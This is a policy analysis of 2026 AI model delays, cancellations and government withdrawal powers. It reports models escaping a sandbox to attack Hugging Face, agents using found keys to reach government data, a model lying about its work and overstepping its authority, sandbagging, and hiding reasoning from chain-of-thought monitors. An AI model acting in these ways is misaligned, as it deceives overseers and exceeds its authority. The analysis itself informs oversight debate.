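Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) notes that Mythos's abilities brought regulatory scrutiny even though Anthropic had restricted its release, and that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on the model on 3 September. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms, so the ban was not a punishment for holding Mythos back. Still, another developer could conclude that restricting a release does little to win the government's goodwill.

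OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July, nearly two months before its next major model. If the request came after 12 June, OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the government had just forced a competitor's model offline.

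OpenAI instead made GPT-5.6 generally available while UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks, and treated them as faults to repair. OpenAI says it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It now also checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods still fail, and has a rapid-response programme that works around the clock on new ones.

OpenAI therefore narrowed access at the government's request and widened it while testers were still getting past the safeguards. It can defend both decisions. A short limited release has few drawbacks, and a company that waited for a model without universal jailbreaks might never release one. But a universal jailbreak is broader than the bypass that led to Fable 5 being taken offline, so the GPT-5.6 case also shows how serious a safeguard failure leading developers will tolerate when nobody forces them to stop.

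### The slowdown of Astra

OpenAI's next delay followed an accident during testing. In July 2026 the company disclosed that, during a test of their ability to write exploits, its models had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named.

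OpenAI deactivated the unnamed model but did not announce that it would withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. It says retrospective tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If the tests were realistic, that is a sound technical reason for treating the two models differently. Deactivating the unnamed model also took nothing away from customers.

OpenAI later simulated the conditions of the incident and gave models the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra, the company's next major model, never tried. OpenAI therefore continued to rely on external safeguards for Sol, knowing that the model would often break the rules without them.

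After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It used the time to isolate its training systems, extend monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger training runs for longer.

#### From 7 August to the launch

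A few weeks later, on the evening of 6 August, OpenAI made the decision that affected Astra's release. After several days of internal tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), including during training.

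A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. But OpenAI knew that officials might act if it did not, because in July Jeffrey Kessler had reminded developers that his bureau could limit the spread of their models. Still, no official is known to have asked for this delay, and OpenAI's own framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model.

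On 18 August, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work, and Altman said that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The company also faced pressure from its own staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including the heads of safety systems and ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause also helped OpenAI commercially, because losing more researchers would have set back its work.

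Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in the same week. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but only after the company mistakenly connected them to the internet. On 14 August it said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies could have been right, since they had different models and different evidence, but outsiders had no common test for checking either judgement.

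OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. OpenAI had never published a launch date, so the release may have been delayed by less than 27 days. Organisations in its trusted access programme received Astra first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to other vetted defenders later.

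#### A weakness disclosed at launch

OpenAI released Astra even though one layer of protection had weakened. The company monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over these notes than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in them. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes hide its activity during sabotage tasks.

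OpenAI justified releasing Astra on the grounds that it had evaded the monitors mainly when told to, and that in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That is a reasonable argument about the total risk, but it gives less assurance that anyone would find out if the tests were mistaken, because a model that behaves well and a model that hides its bad behaviour can look the same to a weakened monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, but it did not delay the release until it had done so.

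Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the slowdown could be a guide for later cases. In her view, pacing means that a company gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than a fixed delay. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in control (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). The two positions are compatible, because Toner was describing how to release one model responsibly, while Aguirre doubts that companies should be building such models at all.

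### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September OpenAI paused training again, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to reach Department of Education data, though all of it turned out to be public. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

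Three days later, the company dropped a finished model. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, broke the story in the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had become worse in two respects:

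- **Honesty.** It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done.
- **Staying within its authority.** It pressed on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

News organisations described the decision differently. The Journal wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model, and an Associated Press story published by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), called the decision a delay. "Cancellation" fits the later events best, because OpenAI turned to improving the safety of later models and next launched GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement.

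OpenAI announced the decision the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington and Altman was due to address OpenAI's annual developer conference. The timing was convenient, because the company was under criticism for runaway agents and had much to gain from showing restraint in public. Its reasons may still be true, and it gave up a real product, but the account of what was wrong with the model comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

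The cancellation also had a limited effect on OpenAI's customers, who missed an upgrade but lost nothing they were using. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. Counting from an October launch, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks for the next upgrade.

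The successor left some doubts about honesty. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reduced these omissions with extra instructions in its coding product. Jain had described the company's bar for safety and alignment as "extremely high", but OpenAI published no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet or whether OpenAI judged the two models by different standards.

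### The cases compared

The table compares six decisions on the same points, including the withdrawal of Fable 5 that the government imposed.

| Model | Already public? | What the company knew | What customers went without | Who pressed for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | The new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm | The new version; the old one returned within days | Users and outside evaluators | One abandoned update |
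| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | The model had Anthropic's strongest cyber abilities so far | General access, for about two months until Fable 5 | Anthropic | General sales, and a dispute over who had access |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | No | Testers kept finding universal jailbreaks | General access until July | The US government | Not known |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes | Researchers had bypassed one safeguard | The whole model, for 18 days | The US government, against Anthropic's wishes | Loss of service for every customer |
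| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | No | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | The model, for up to 27 days; advanced cyber abilities for longer | OpenAI, under pressure after the Hugging Face incident | A later launch, and more interruptions for users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | The model deceived users and exceeded its authority | The whole model; a successor came after 50 days | OpenAI's researchers | One finished model |

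OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to hold back unreleased models, sometimes for weeks, but neither chose to take a released flagship offline while it repaired a safeguard. The nearest exception is GPT-4o, where OpenAI replaced one version of the product with another. Anthropic could have done something similar in June by moving Fable 5's customers to the weaker Opus 4.8, but those customers would have lost much more than GPT-4o's users did.

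### Why companies hold back more readily before launch

When the evidence was incomplete, the companies were more cautious about an unreleased model than a released one. In August OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. In June Anthropic kept Fable 5 available because nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to harm. Differences between the two companies do not fully explain this, since Anthropic itself had withheld Mythos Preview in April without waiting for anyone to demonstrate an attack.

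Anthropic could answer that the facts of the two cases also differed. If the Fable 5 bypass offered attackers nothing new, a company could have applied one strict standard to every model and still kept Fable 5 online while withholding Mythos Preview. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic relaxed its standard after launch. But because both companies' frameworks focus on the decision to release, the default shifts at launch from withholding a model to keeping it available, even when nobody intends that.

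Cost, the more obvious explanation, may explain less than it seems to. Delaying a launch breaks no customer's software, so the one-off cost of disruption (*D* in the rule for comparing costs) is close to zero. With the invented figures used earlier, an 18-day withdrawal is worthwhile if the daily chance of serious harm is above 1 in 2,000. Without disruption, the threshold for an 18-day delay is only slightly lower, at 1 in 2,500. Disruption matters much more when the repair is quick. For a two-day repair, the threshold is about 1 in 770 after launch and still 1 in 2,500 before it.

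The difference between withdrawing a model and delaying its release can be larger for the company than for everyone combined. Customers and investors see a withdrawal as a sign that a safeguard has failed, just when the company is defending that safeguard in public, while a delay can look like diligence. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and investors are likely to forgive a launch delayed by a few weeks more readily than a recall.

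OpenAI had a commercial reason not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that lies about its work or uses tools without permission endangers the customer who pays for it. A cyber jailbreak mostly harms third parties, so a company that cancels an unreliable agent may still tolerate weak protection against jailbreaks. The restrictions on Mythos Preview and on Astra's cyber abilities are therefore better evidence that companies are willing to protect outsiders than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 is, even though the cancellation was the more dramatic step.

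A developer can use this difference by releasing a model in stages. While only a few organisations have the model, the developer can still respond to a weakness by postponing the wider launch. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguard within three days of its public release. If Amazon and a few similar companies had been able to attack the finished safeguards for two weeks beforehand, they might have found the bypass while Anthropic could still delay the release. Astra's first stage was to last only days. In a longer stage, a few dozen organisations would still miss some weaknesses because they cannot search as widely as the public, and everyone else would wait longer for the model.

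### Staff doubts about the next models

Holding a model back is also a limited safety measure, because the company can keep using it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. They also said these models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

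The report gives two technical reasons for the concern:

- **Gaming the reward.** Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. A more capable model becomes better at cheating to get the reward, including by getting around safety measures.
- **Hiding the reasoning.** The most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. OpenAI had disclosed a milder form of this problem with Astra, under test conditions, in September.

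Some staff think researchers can solve the control problem, while others think the companies should stop training new models. A third option is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell outsiders products built with them, for example in science or mathematics. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The third option resembles the restricted release of Mythos Preview but is much stricter. It would deal fairly well with misuse, because criminals could not jailbreak a model without access to it. It would do much less to prevent harm from a model acting on its own. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, and one of the two models involved had never been released. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost,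 and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The number of sources makes it credible that the doubts are widespread, but all of them are anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The doubts also don't show what the companies will do. OpenAI's record in September suggests that researchers' objections can stop a launch, but the company already had a comparable model on sale and a successor on the way. The harder case would be a model that staff consider unsafe, with no adequate substitute and a competitor about to match it. Freedman told Axios that how long companies hold back will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

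### Decisions that nobody announces

Six cases from two companies are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is biased. Companies have reason to announce a delay, which makes them look careful, and much less reason to announce that they found a weakness and launched anyway. Suppose a developer finds 20 serious weaknesses in a year, postpones launches over four of them and accepts the other 16. If it publicises only the postponements, outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that found only four weaknesses and postponed a launch over each.

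The companies also supplied most of the facts about the cases that became public. OpenAI ran the tests that put Astra at the Critical level, decided which safeguards were sufficient and judged that they were ready. Zeff's account of GPT-6.1 Astra relies largely on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. Outside testers can check some of this for a released model, as UK AISI did for GPT-5.6, but they rarely can for a cancelled one, so nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how dangerous GPT-6.1 Astra was or whether other companies sell models that behave just as badly.

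Companies sometimes disclose the weaknesses they accept when releasing a model. OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability on the day it released the model, and Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. Those disclosures let customers and critics argue about whether the companies should have waited. When a company doesn't disclose a weakness it has accepted, that argument can't begin until an outsider finds the weakness, as Amazon's researchers did in June, or someone exploits it.

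## Who should be able to order a withdrawal

A developer decides whether to withdraw a model unless someone else has the power to order it. In June 2026 the US government relied on export law for that power. Export law exists mainly to keep sensitive American technology away from foreign adversaries. It let officials act within a day, but it was poorly suited to the problem, and lawyers doubt that it covered the ordinary customers who lost access.

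### The legal basis of the June directive

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. BIS can change them by publishing a proposal and waiting for comments, or it can send an "is informed" letter, telling one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. As Rozenshtein explains, that requirement takes effect immediately, without notice or comment.

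The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop US firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. According to Just Security, they often precede broader, public restrictions. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national.

The law firm analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

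- **Emerging technology.** The 2018 Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's lawyers think public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the Commerce Department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that worry does not explain why users with no apparent connection to military intelligence, such as a hospital in Norway, would need a licence.

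On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the evidence (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other developers' models had the same ability, whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

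Export law also divides users by citizenship and residency, which has little to do with the danger. An American criminal can misuse a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign criminal can, yet the letter left US citizens and permanent residents free to use Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. If the company had already been verifying citizenship and residency, it could have obeyed the letter and kept selling the unrepaired model to Americans. Lutnick would then have needed another legal power to take it offline.

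### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The order treated access to a model as an export. Inside the United States, this depends on the deemed export rule, which covers only releases of technology or source code. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign staff fairly well if they handle the model's weights, because the weights are the technology. It fits customers less well, because they only send questions and receive answers, and the weights never leave Anthropic's computers.

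In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS itself took the view that using cloud software from abroad is not an export, as long as the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, a change that would hardly be needed if the law already covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines two arguments the government could make. The first concerns distillation, in which a foreign lab asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned about this, so the government could argue that giving access to the model hands over the technology. But BIS has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that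 a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it.

Rozenshtein raised the other argument, that a single answer from the model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop something already on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. The customer does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no controlled item that they would help develop.

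Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard and Mayer Brown analyses, which are more sceptical, deserve more weight because they drew on the letter itself. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended a week later, so the court had less reason to settle the question.

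A narrower order would have been legally safer but nearly useless. If Lutnick had controlled only the weights, Anthropic's foreign researchers, perhaps including people needed for the repair, would have lost access to them, while the public could have kept using Fable 5. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know which models worried the government, but the legal doubt about remote use would remain.

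### The terms on which the controls ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two letters. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance of the model reaching the wrong people. He allowed organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but made no such exemption for Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, the less guarded version of the model, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the more heavily guarded one.

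The letter of 30 June lifted the licence requirement on both models, with conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Thomas and colleagues quote Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments.

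Anthropic published its own list of four commitments on the same day:

- It will give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
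- It will work with competitors and the government on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

These commitments would have helped in June, because officials could have tested the safeguards before the launch and learned of Amazon's finding from Anthropic. The reserved power is more troubling, because "should circumstances change" could cover almost anything, including events unrelated to Anthropic's conduct. A company in that position has good reason to agree to informal requests it thinks are mistaken, and the department can make them without publishing anything or facing a court.

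### The executive order and how it has worked

The executive order of 2 June, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the government's official process for new models. It directs agencies to test models' cyber abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

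All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It contains no procedure for withdrawing a released model or dealing with a failed safeguard. Just Security argued that the president could not have added a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

Officials influenced the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, without an order. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, though Sam Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment was probably not its only reason for cooperating. On 8 July the administration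 cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. Its author, Adam Conner, works for a progressive think tank that often criticises Trump. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models too. He mainly objects to unlimited power exercised in secret. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

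Critics on the right made similar complaints. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that even the administration does not seem to know what a company must do to get approval for a model as capable as Mythos. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned two weeks later that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

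"Licensing" is slightly too strong a word, because a company that released a model without asking would not violate the executive order, though it would risk receiving a letter like Anthropic's. In one respect this is worse for developers than a licence, because an applicant can usually find out what a licence requires.

### Two bills that would let the government stop a model

A few days before the June directive, Dario Amodei had proposed giving the government a similar power. In an essay quoted by Rozenshtein, he wrote that the government should be able to block or deter a model's release if third-party assessment found that the model presented "unacceptable risks". He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He left open how quickly the government could act and who would hear an appeal.

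In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a much narrower power than Amodei's essay suggested. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

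*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The court would already have examined much of that harm in deciding whether the risk was catastrophic, but the draft still gives the developer an extra argument after the government has proved its main case.

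The evaluators are another weak point. They could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies". Anthropic later promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. After what happened in June, the company had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. But the draft would give every developer the same protection, including those with far weaker safeguards than Fable 5's.

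The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary act first and justify the decision afterwards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the procedure:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close to allow it.
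2. The order must give its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for ending them. It expires after 45 days.
3. To restrict the model for longer, the Secretary must make a written finding. That order expires after 90 days, and renewal requires a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

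The bill's threshold for catastrophe is nearly the same as the one in Anthropic's draft. For help with weapons, including cyber weapons, the bill counts only assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available". The legal test would therefore include the question disputed in June, whether weaker models could do the same work.

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and had covered Fable 5, a provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, so the Act would not have guaranteed customers a shorter wait than the actual 18 days. It would have required Lutnick to find an imminent risk of catastrophe and to tell Anthropic in writing what was wrong and what would end the restriction. Nothing published about Amazon's report comes close to supporting that finding. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would probably have stayed online while the two sides argued in court.

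The FRONTIER Act has two gaps. It makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited military intelligence, so a later Secretary could argue that export letters remain available. The Act also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. A dangerous model trained with fewer operations would not be covered.

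### European and state law

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, so it can require a repair well before a catastrophe is imminent. It can fine a provider that does not comply. But an evaluation takes time, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, after the Fable 5 dispute had ended.

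An order from the Commission would apply only to the European market. A developer could probably comply without withdrawing the model worldwide, because a user's location is easier to check than their nationality.

California, New York and Illinois each have a law that mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that Illinois stands out for requiring independent audits. None of the three laws gives officials a specific power to withdraw a model. Only California's was in force in June, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

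California's law could still matter when a safeguard fails, because the state can fine a large developer for not following its own published framework. If a company promised in its framework to block a subject within 24 hours of a serious jailbreak, the state could fine it for missing the deadline. But a company can avoid this liability by leaving such promises out, as most now do.

The table compares the ways in which a model can be withdrawn.

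| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | The developer's executives | Its own tests and usage records | Within hours | None for outsiders |
| June 2026 directive | The Commerce Secretary, with the president's approval | An assessment that officials did not publish | The same day | A licence application or a lawsuit |
| Amodei's proposal | The government | Third-party assessment | Not specified | Protection against arbitrary decisions, with no details |
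| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court | The Commerce Department's proof of imminent catastrophic risk | As fast as the court acts | The developer can contest the case in court |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Immediately, if the danger requires it | Expedited hearing, then federal courts |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Usually its own evaluation of the model | No fixed time | EU courts |
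| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | Published frameworks and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | No power to order withdrawal | Not applicable |

### Whether a developer must report a harmless jailbreak

Officials can use these powers only if they hear about a weakness, and the laws do little to ensure that they will. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A user tricking a model into giving a forbidden answer does not count unless serious harm follows. The same is probably true in New York and Illinois, which have similar laws.

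The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that someone finds in a test and never uses would not count as one.

The FRONTIER Act would go further in some respects. As the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of its four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. A developer would have to report a loss of control, for example, even if nobody was hurt. Jailbreaks are not among the four, but large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models. That would cover a jailbreak that gave real help with a weapon, but not one that exposed a few known software flaws.

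*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) requires the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. If new information shows that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds, the verifier must tell both the government and the developer within seven days, which might bring more jailbreaks to light. Under this rule, the verifier rather than Anthropic would have had to decide whether Amazon's finding undermined the assessment of Fable 5, but only if Anthropic or Amazon had told the verifier about it.

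Anthropic's promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks goes beyond what these laws clearly require. The promise is formally voluntary, but Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke it. Developers that have made no such promise need not report a harmless jailbreak. Requiring them to report every jailbreak would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, so a reporting duty would need a severity threshold, which could be based on the severity scales now in draft.

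### Company discretion and official discretion

A developer usually knows much more about a weakness in its model than an official does, because it holds the usage records and can reproduce the technique. Officials may know more about the attackers. They reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and a company has few ways to investigate that. The government can also ask every developer to make the same repair, which no company can do alone.

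The developer's judgement is less trustworthy because the developer earns money while the model stays available. Anthropic's draft bill shows that this interest can also affect the rules a developer proposes. Zvi, whom Hashim quotes, concluded from the bill that Anthropic is more afraid of rules being enforced against itself than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. That may be unfair to a company that the government had shut down without giving reasons, but it is a good argument against letting any developer set the threshold for its own withdrawal.

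The risk with officials is that they may act arbitrarily or corruptly. Transformer called the June order arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and applied no agreed threshold. Conner worries that a president could let only one party use a new model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But if the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was fair or corrupt, and an honest official cannot prove that it was fair.

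These weaknesses matter less if an official's first decision is short-lived. With the invented costs used earlier ($20 million for each day offline and $90 million for disruption), a mistaken withdrawal that a judge reversed after three days would cost $150 million. One that lasted the full 45 days of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would cost $990 million. A 45-day limit is therefore too long unless the expedited hearing takes place within days. Waiting for a court before acting, as in Anthropic's draft, avoids the cost of a mistaken withdrawal but leaves the public exposed if the danger is real.

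Even in the three-day case, disruption accounts for $90 million of the $150 million. An official can avoid most of that disruption by ordering the developer to block the affected subject and leave the rest of the model available. The FRONTIER Act would allow such an order because it would let the Secretary restrict a model as well as suspend it. Export law is poorly suited to such orders because it controls who may receive a technology, not which questions a model may answer. In June, officials got the subject blocked only by negotiating for it after the whole model had gone offline.

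## Whether a reputation for safety creates a stricter duty

Export law and the bills before Congress do not hold a developer to a stricter standard because it is known for caution, but David Sacks did. On 13 June he wrote that Anthropic had put keeping its consumer model online ahead of safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he called this inconsistent with its image as a safety-first lab that had lobbied for treating Mythos as a cyberweapon. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch.

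The complaint combines three claims:

- Anthropic broke a promise.
- It contradicted its own account of the danger.
- A company that profits from trust owes more than its rivals.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic never promised that Fable 5's safeguards would be impossible to bypass. It conceded at launch that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and SecurityWeek quoted it as saying that it expected adversaries "to be motivated to try to circumvent our safety measures". It also had not promised to withdraw a model after a cyber jailbreak, since its safety policy no longer contained a promise to withdraw and did not cover cyberattacks.

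The advance warning is a good answer to anyone who was shocked that a jailbreak existed, but a weaker one to Sacks, who objected mainly to how Anthropic responded. A company that warns that some jailbreaks are inevitable still has to act when someone reports one.

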